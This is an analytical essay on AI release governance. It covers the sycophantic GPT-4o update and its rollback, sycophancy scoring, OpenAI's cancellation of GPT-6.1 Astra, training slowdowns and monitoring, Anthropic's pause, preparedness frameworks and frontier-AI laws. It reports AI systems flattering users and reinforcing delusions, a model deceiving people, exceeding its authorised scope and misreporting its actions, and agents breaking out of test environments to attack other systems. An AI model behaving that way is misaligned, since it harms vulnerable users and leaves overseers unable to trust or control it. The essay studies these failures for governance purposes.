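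For HH, a week would probably have been enough. The testers' complaint was specific enough to check with a small experiment. Staff could have sent 100 bad business ideas to the old and new versions, hidden which version wrote each reply, and had reviewers count the undeserved praise. A qualitative warning is most useful when a company can use it to decide what to measure next. If a fault is still too hard to measure, someone has to judge how bad it would be if the testers were right. It could be very bad in a product that many people used for deeply personal advice.

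OpenAI accepted much of this reasoning in its post-mortem. It promised to

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as launch-blocking;
- block launches on qualitative evidence or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing before any user gets a model;
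- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, with new tests for sycophancy and for how well models follow the Model Spec;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The second promise was the biggest change, because until then OpenAI had used its results on hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. This promise would have applied directly to HH. But the company did not specify who could block a launch, how much concern among testers would be enough to block it, or what would lift the block. An executive who wanted to release a model like HH could still decide that the qualitative evidence was too weak.

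According to a Georgetown Law brief, by the end of July OpenAI had published only general summaries of its repairs and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The brief also lists departures from OpenAI's safety teams and shorter safety tests in the year before the update. These may reflect the company's priorities, but the brief has no evidence that the departing staff would have reviewed a change to ChatGPT's personality.

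### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March called GG, which it described as more balanced. Altman had acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

This was an early test of the new policy. OpenAI had announced that bad behaviour should stop a release, but it kept a model with the same fault in use because of its performance. That choice can reasonably be defended, since GG was evidently less extreme than HH and many users would have noticed if ChatGPT had become worse at coding. OpenAI also changed GG's system prompt to reduce the flattery, but it acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that changing a system prompt affects a model less than further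 training does.

In May, after the rollback, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent 21 days talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a form of mathematics that could bring down the internet, according to Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. The Times reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters could not establish how many of these crises would have happened anyway, and the known cases don't show how common such crises are among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. But Brooks's experience fits Altman's admission that the problem was older and wider than HH.

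Altman later said serious problems affected a very small percentage of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told the Times that the company might be understating the risk, because studies suggest 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking. These figures suggest that more people could be vulnerable than a count of current emergencies would show. They are compatible with OpenAI's 0.07 per cent, because a tendency towards delusional thinking is much more common than a crisis.

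### Sycophancy gets a score

OpenAI's best evidence of improvement came with GPT-5 in August 2025. Staff took conversations that resembled real use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On an offline evaluation where lower scores are better, a recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

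In the earlier example with half the weight on ratings, the flattering reply led by 0.10. Suppose a grader gives it a sycophancy score of 0.8 and gives the candid reply 0.1. If engineers subtract a fifth of that score from each reply's reward, the flattering reply loses 0.16 and the candid one loses 0.02, which leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.04. OpenAI could therefore keep training on ratings without rewarding flattery over candor.

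Scoring sycophancy also created a new target. A model could learn to avoid the kinds of flattery that the grader recognises and keep subtler ones, as Goodhart's law would predict. Experts cited by Georgetown Law warn about sycophancy that is harder to detect than the April version's. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2025) thought a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Human testers remain useful partly because they can notice faults that the score misses.

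When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it was still developing reliable tests for emotional dependence and other kinds of mental distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It then consulted more than 170 mental health experts and updated the model on 3 October. On a difficult automated test of conversations about mental health, 92 per cent of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standard, compared with 27 per cent for the August version. OpenAI chose conversations that models were likely to fail on, so the 27 per cent doesn't represent ordinary use, but it shows how much room for improvement the company found once it had a test.

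Clinicians found a more modest improvement. They judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, and 42 per cent fewer in conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

In October, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but could not recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had improved its safeguards in long conversations and reported more than 95 per cent reliability in a new set of them.

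In August, OpenAI moved the Model Behavior team, which had objected to HH, into Post Training, the larger group that improves models after their first stage of training. This could let the team shape the rewards early on instead of objecting to the result later. It also meant that the team now reported to the head of the group whose models it checked. The published accounts don't show which effect was stronger.

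### Code Orange

Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. The safer model took away something valuable from people who had relied on GPT-4o for comfort, and OpenAI could see their dissatisfaction much sooner than it could see any crises the new model had prevented.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four employees who had access to the company's Slack. The message linked to a memo that listed goals, including a 5 per cent increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

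OpenAI faced real competition from Google, whose Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, according to PPC Land. A growth target is also not evidence that OpenAI planned to make users dependent. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company aimed for healthy engagement and paid attention to whether people returned because "that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

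The goal is weak because it counts useful and harmful returns alike. Suppose 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, on an average of 3.5 days. That makes 400 million users on a typical day. OpenAI could reach its goal by attracting 40 million new people with the same habits, or by getting its existing users to come back on an average of 3.675 days a week. The extra visits might come from students who find it helpful or from people who have stopped talking to their friends. HH had also increased daily returns in its A/B test.

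That same month OpenAI restored some of ChatGPT's warmth and let users choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". OpenAI also planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and said it would ask a new council of outside experts how this might affect users' well-being.

In 2020, OpenAI staff had disagreed about similar risks with Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create artificial friends. Many users fell in love with these friends, and some employees thought adults should be free to do so. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm from chatbots built to keep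 people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. By 2025 the company had much better safety tests, but it also had a growth target.

In December Altman went further and declared a "code red" to improve the everyday experience of ChatGPT, including its speed, reliability and personalisation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he asked staff to delay work on AI agents and advertising. Delaying advertising postponed revenue, and faster, more reliable answers benefit nearly everyone. Personalisation needs more care, because OpenAI had found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

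### Growth, retirement and lawsuits in 2026

Early in 2026, according to The Decoder, Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 per cent a month. If the safer model had driven users away in the autumn, the effect did not last. OpenAI also appears to have kept many of its new safeguards during this growth. In February, admirers of GPT-4o complained that GPT-5.2, the newest model, discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model. Neither fact shows what caused the growth, but together they weaken the argument that OpenAI had to tolerate sycophancy to keep its users.

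OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, despite these protests. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The true number may be several times higher, since the Times had reported hundreds of millions of daily users a year earlier. The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to upset a devoted group, but it is weaker evidence that the company would accept a loss of engagement to prevent harm, because so few users still chose the model.

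The courts have not yet decided how much harm GPT-4o did. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI for wrongful death that August. According to the Times, ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended and gave him instructions for a noose. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the HH update, so the update can't explain how those conversations started. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (July 2026) said the case would put chatbot sycophancy before a jury.

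On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safer than it was, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged emotional dependence. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* explains the states' argument that people come to trust a highly agreeable chatbot because it is agreeable, so its bad advice influences them more. Arizona also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged use, including by children. OpenAI says it has safeguards and continues to strengthen them.

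These are allegations, and OpenAI can cite the improvements it measured in GPT-5 in response. Levy (2026) noted in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits came soon after Meta agreed to settle the states' claims over children's safety. If the suits against OpenAI also make internal documents public, the messages in the Model Behavior team's Slack channel could show how clearly the testers had described the fault before OpenAI released HH.

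## Models held back after safety review in 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that had done badly in safety tests. The company had already slowed some of its training in August. Seventeen months before the cancellation, it had released the flattering HH update despite its testers' unease. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 decisions comes from the two companies.

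### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI meant GPT-6.1 Astra to power ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, especially at working without human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in support of the decision that the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The evaluations covered whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised and how it reported its actions. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company saw high levels of deception and that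 the model was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

Exceeding instructions and misreporting actions are more dangerous together. A user can often undo the damage if an agent honestly reports that it exceeded its instructions, but may not discover it until much later if the agent misreports what it did. People also check less often on a model that works well alone, so the improvement in independent work that would have sold GPT-6.1 Astra also made its faults more serious.

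OpenAI gave few details. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the company had not publicly defined what staying within scope and authorisation means. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it missed the standard narrowly or by a long way.

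The decision had a commercial cost. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it became public the day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for software developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that same month, so it still had new products to sell. It also planned to build later versions on the same base model, which preserved much of the work. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned for an upgrade. In December the security company Gray Swan reported that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than any other model in its public comparison. That result is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't directly measure the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1.

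GPT-6 Astra, the older model that OpenAI kept on sale, also had problems. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI's own coding simulation, however, had suggested an improvement. Whether a model seems worse than its predecessor can depend on who designs the test, and a model that is no worse may still be unsafe.

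### OpenAI's slowdown in August

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyberattack capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI used that rating for models that could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

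OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while staff used smaller runs to study how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to Astra's capabilities, its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and rapid progress in its internal research. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

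OpenAI also described a new monitoring system for training and tests in which capable models use tools. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In most of the earlier reviews, by contrast, the launch went ahead unless someone could prove harm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring required about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

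Many Astra projects had to wait until staff could move them into more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so some capabilities work had to wait. In most of the earlier cases, it was harm assessment that lost time when a schedule slipped.

Despite the slowdown, OpenAI released Astra in September. It had concluded on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold and had set stronger safeguards for it. If those safeguards were adequate, this is roughly how a review gate should work. However, OpenAI's April 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. Some work on Astra continued in August under the new security rules, so whether OpenAI strictly followed the framework depends on whether those rules counted as suitable safeguards.

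### Anthropic's pause in November

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that risk prevention needed time to catch up with capabilities, and that commercial incentives could make the risks worse. The leaders of other large AI companies supported his call for a slowdown, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

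The second essay by Anthropic's CEO, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November. In it he disclosed that Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also revealed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called the company's actions voluntary first steps that it hoped to formalise over time.

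A model can still cause harm while its general release is paused, because the company can use it internally or give it to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI, before any release. The delay in training could reduce that kind of risk if it covers the models that are hardest to control.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that Anthropic had sometimes done the right thing at a cost, but thought that at other times it had not. He was unconvinced by Amodei's idea of a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. The leading company also encourages its rivals to build powerful AI faster, so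 the practices they copy must be good enough to offset this.

### What makes a review gate hold

The Bing and Bard cases showed how companies can bypass a safety review, narrow its scope or edit its advice. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 give a better idea of what helps a review remain effective.

A company should set its criteria before it sees the results, because a team with a launch date will have a reason to propose a lower pass mark afterwards. Lehane (2026) described OpenAI's alignment test for internal use in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* on 9 September, when the test was already compulsory for Astra. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 nearly three weeks later.

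The criteria should also limit how often a team can retest a model. If an unsafe model has a one-in-five chance of passing a test by luck, and engineers retest it after small changes that don't fix the fault, the chance of at least one pass rises to 49 per cent after three attempts and 67 per cent after five. Barez warned about GPT-6.1 that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the underlying problem. A company that releases a repaired model should test it on tasks its engineers have not seen.

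Someone must also have the power to stop the release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses has that power. Company leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee oversees the decisions, and the board can reverse them. Jain explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1, but under these rules a head of safety systems could have ordered it only with the chief executive's authority.

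One advantage of this arrangement is that a chief executive is easier to hold responsible than a group of advisers. The weakness is that the chief executive also answers for revenue. Such a gate can work well under a cautious chief executive and stop working under a less cautious successor, even if the written rules don't change.

Cancelling a model is easier early in the release process. The alignment test comes before wide internal use, when a company has made fewer promises to customers. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 before its planned launch month and had a recent model to fall back on, as it would have had if it had cancelled GPT-4o in 2024. Cancelling would be much harder for a company whose only new product failed a test just before launch.

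Decisions to overrule reviewers need a record, because otherwise nobody can tell how often they happen. OpenAI promises in its framework to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The company also promises to publish its reasons for major releases. However, the framework does not expressly require leaders to record when or why they overrule the group. A simple list of each recommendation, each final decision and the reasons for any difference would show the board how often this happens.

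### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A gate also depends on people willing to report bad news. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can raise concerns about possible violations, and the company promises to investigate. On 9 October 2026, eleven days after it cancelled GPT-6.1, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating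 with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

AI companies have strong reasons to protect sensitive information. A leak of model weights or security details could help criminals, and safety staff can mishandle secrets like anyone else. But outside evaluators depend on employees speaking frankly. Outsiders would have to see the messages and the policy to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

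The dismissals could weaken OpenAI's gates even if they were justified. Colleagues who can't see the evidence may conclude that it is safer to tell evaluators too little. OpenAI could reduce this risk by writing down what staff may share with evaluators and having someone independent review any dismissal that involves such contact. The issue became more pressing in November, when the company agreed to let METR and three other organisations place evaluators inside it.

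California's law on frontier AI protects employees who report certain serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with authority to act. It does not list private evaluators such as METR. An employee who first tells an evaluator about a danger may therefore have less protection than one who tells the state.

### Strong gates or unusual pressure

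Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the companies faced pressure from AI workers and a federal regulator. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back international work on ways to slow automated AI development. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had begun an investigation that summer and had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October.

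On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

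OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The report doesn't show how many employees share these fears. Anthropic disclosed its pause six days later. Employees may have influenced the decision to pause, or they may have known that the company had already made it.

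Pressure explains why the companies became more careful, but it doesn't easily explain why OpenAI cancelled the model it did. In September, OpenAI released three models and dropped a fourth after it did poorly on two tests. A company that only wanted to look cautious could have delayed any of the four, and probably wouldn't have done so the day before a conference. Jackson also rejected the idea that the cancellation was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems.

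The pressure probably made the tests stricter, and GPT-6.1 then failed them. OpenAI wrote in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. The legal risk had also increased. If OpenAI had released the model and it had deceived a customer, the failed tests would have been powerful evidence in court.

Neither company has yet shown what it would do under less favourable conditions. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 when it had other strong models and politicians and journalists were watching closely. Holding back a model would be harder in a year with little public scrutiny, a rival in the lead and no recent model to sell.

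### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Companies can also change the rules a model has to meet. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its medium-risk limit for releasing models, along with the low and medium ratings, which it said had played no part in practice. It could now release a model with "High" capability if its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

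The new framework also covered what OpenAI would do if a rival released a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then reduce its own safeguards in that area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out several conditions. The company would first have to

- confirm rigorously that the risks had changed;
- judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
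- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI reasoned that a reckless release by another developer could greatly increase the risk to the world and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. If a criminal can get dangerous help from another model, a refusal by ChatGPT prevents less harm, but the safeguards still inconvenience honest users. OpenAI included the last condition to avoid what it called a race to the bottom.

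In this invented example, OpenAI's model receives 1,000 dangerous requests each month, and its safeguards stop all but 50. A rival then releases a model that answers 600 of every 1,000 such requests. OpenAI relaxes its safeguards, and its model now answers 500. If 90% of the people who get the 450 additional answers would have got the same help from the rival, the change allows 45 more dangerous requests to succeed. If only half would have, it allows 225 more. OpenAI's safeguards are stricter than the rival's in both cases, so whether the change is acceptable depends on an estimate of what these people would otherwise have done, and OpenAI makes that estimate itself.

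Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework divided experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, described the new structure as more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But the reviewer concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

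### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy to remove its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. In his November essay, Amodei also argued against a general pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could bring great benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

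In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

Anthropic's argument is strongest when a pause would make the company lose its place among the leaders and have little effect on anyone else. It is weaker if the company's own model is the main danger, because a rival's progress doesn't make that model safer. A promise to pause also has some value even if the company never has to keep it, because engineers who know that a failed test will stop training have a reason to prepare safeguards in advance. That reason largely disappears if managers can wait until a test fails to decide whether to pause.

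Anthropic held models back nine months after dropping the commitments, which supports its claim that it can act responsibly without a binding promise. But the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and it would be under the most pressure to do so when a competitor overtakes it.

Public changes are still better than secret ones. OpenAI's clause at least requires it to announce when it relaxes its safeguards, and researchers could read and criticise Anthropic's new policy. A rule that nobody could change would also have prevented OpenAI from making its standards stricter in August. A company could make its promises more reliable by requiring a delay and board approval before it relaxes a standard, while letting stricter rules apply at once. The delay would prevent it from weakening a standard in the same week that a model failed it.

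### Should a company decide alone?

Jackson approved of the GPT-6.1 decision but thought it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it. He argued that every developer has a financial incentive to offer the best model on the market, and that even if OpenAI behaved sensibly, trailing companies such as Google, SpaceXAI and Meta might not. He also distrusted OpenAI itself because it had repeatedly failed to secure its models and had apparently not told Australian officials for weeks that its agents had accessed government medical data.

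OpenAI accepts much of this argument. Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that no company could meet the challenge alone and that the leading developers "largely set their own rules". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by developers and for government measures that change their incentives. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day of Amodei's second essay, proposed shared safety standards while defending competition as a source of progress and a protection against the concentration of power.

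Most academics who welcomed the cancellation also wanted outside control. Barez asked for independent oversight and an explanation of how OpenAI reached its decision. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted clear, government-led rules and thought slowing AI down was beside the point.

A company should always be free to keep its own product off the market. The disagreement is about whether the company's approval should be enough to release that product. Suppose a company's review catches 80 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly stops 10 per cent of safe ones, and an outside reviewer does equally well. If both must approve a release and their mistakes are unrelated, they will catch 96 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly stop 19 per cent of safe ones. The second review is worthwhile if an unsafe model could cause a disaster, but not for a routine update to a spelling tool.

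Outside review helps less when the reviewer relies on the company's own tests, as METR largely did with Mythos 5.1, because the two will then make many of the same mistakes. Outside reviewers can also be slow, badly informed or politically motivated, and a government with the power to stop dangerous models can use it against models its leaders dislike. These are reasons to limit that power to the most capable models and to let courts review its use, but they don't justify leaving the decision solely to a company with billions of dollars at stake.

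### What the law requires of a release

OpenAI has supported the laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois. These laws and the European Union's AI Act apply whether or not a company wants to be careful. In the table, the New York rules come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the Illinois rules from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the EU powers from The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

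| Law | In force | Main requirements or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits every year from 2028 |
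| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers |

The state laws mainly regulate how a company makes and reports its decisions. California also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. A developer may still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any important change.

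This could give companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI describes its legal duties in its Frontier Governance Framework and keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). If the law covers only the first document, regulators may be unable to enforce some of the company's strictest rules.

The penalties also differ greatly. A first violation of New York's law can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company it covers. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days of revenue, or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's power to restrict a model's access to its market could matter more than the fine, because it directly affects whether people there can use the model.

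The European Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. If they are right, the EU can restrict a finished product but has much less control over testing, the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened.

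### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a US law that would cover development as well as release. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The government could block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without human direction.

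A legally required wait would also protect time for harm assessment. Companies now lose ground to competitors with every week of extra testing. If all of them had to wait, safety teams could use those weeks without justifying the delay to their managers. The effect would depend heavily on how the law defined "much stronger", since a developer could split one large improvement into several small ones.

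David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests. The concern is reasonable, because large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones, and rules written with today's leading companies may suit their methods. Barez, who supports independent oversight, also worried that companies might capture a system of outside evaluators.

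Some of Amodei's proposals would be odd choices for a company that mainly wanted protection. He opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, and complying with the new law would not shield them from lawsuits. He also wants states to still be able to pass stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz, who criticised much of the essay, strongly agreed with him on both points. Lehane suggested limiting federal requirements to the few well-funded developers of the most capable systems, which would spare start-ups.

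Even if a law starts well, companies could still capture the regulator, since they will keep lobbying over the details. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by choosing evaluators independently of the companies, paying them from a common fund and publishing the evaluators' disagreements with developers. Without regulation, the existing companies would write their own rules and have even more control over them than they would under a captured regulator.

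## Guardrail metrics, error budgets and pay tied to safety

Outside reviewers and regulators mostly judge a model when a company is about to release it, but product staff make many smaller decisions before and after that point. A company can hold them accountable for harm from those decisions too, by limiting how far a measure of harm may rise during an A/B test, by stopping new releases after too many failures, or by changing how staff earn bonuses.

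### Setting a limit in an A/B test

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse while a team improves its main metric. A chatbot team that wants more daily users might have guardrails for slow answers, complaints and harmful answers. As with a review gate, the company should set each limit before it sees the results.

A company cannot apply "must not get worse" literally, because chance alone makes about half of harmless updates look slightly worse than the old version. The limit therefore allows a margin, such as a 10 per cent rise in the metric. A wide margin may be fine for slow answers, but answers that encourage self-harm need a narrow one.

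The company also has to decide what to do when a test result is unclear. Suppose staff find 50 harmful answers in 50,000 conversations with the old version and 60 in 50,000 with the new one. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 18 per cent to a rise of 75 per cent. The company would release this update if its rule is to block only updates that are clearly worse, but would hold it back if its rule is to release only updates that are clearly within the 10 per cent limit.

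That choice also affects how carefully people test. If the company stops only updates that are clearly worse, a team in a hurry benefits from a small test, because a small test seldom proves anything. If the team must show that the update stayed within the limit, it has a reason to collect more data.

The test needs a great deal of data when the harm is rare. The table shows how many conversations each version needs if the update has not changed the rate of harm. The numbers are for a company that accepts a 5 per cent chance of passing an update that is exactly at the limit, and wants an 80 per cent chance of passing one that leaves the rate unchanged.

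| Harmful answers with the old version | Conversations needed to rule out a 50% rise | Conversations needed to rule out a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 940 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49,400 | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 495,000 | 12.4 million |

A popular chatbot can supply 12 million conversations, but people or software must then judge them. A company can instead track a warning sign that occurs more often than the harm itself, just as road engineers count near misses at a junction where few people die. For harms that develop slowly, it can keep 1 per cent of users on the old version for six months and compare them with everyone else, though those users miss any improvements in the meantime.

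When an update crosses a limit, the team can drop it, repair it and test again, or ask a named person for an exception. Too many guardrails make exceptions routine. If a company has 20 unrelated guardrails and each gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, 64 per cent of harmless updates will set off at least one. Managers who see false alarms every week will soon approve exceptions without much thought. A few guardrails that really stop launches are probably more useful than a long list.

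Small permitted rises also add up over a year if staff compare each update only with the one before. They would see the total if they also compared each update with the version from a year earlier.

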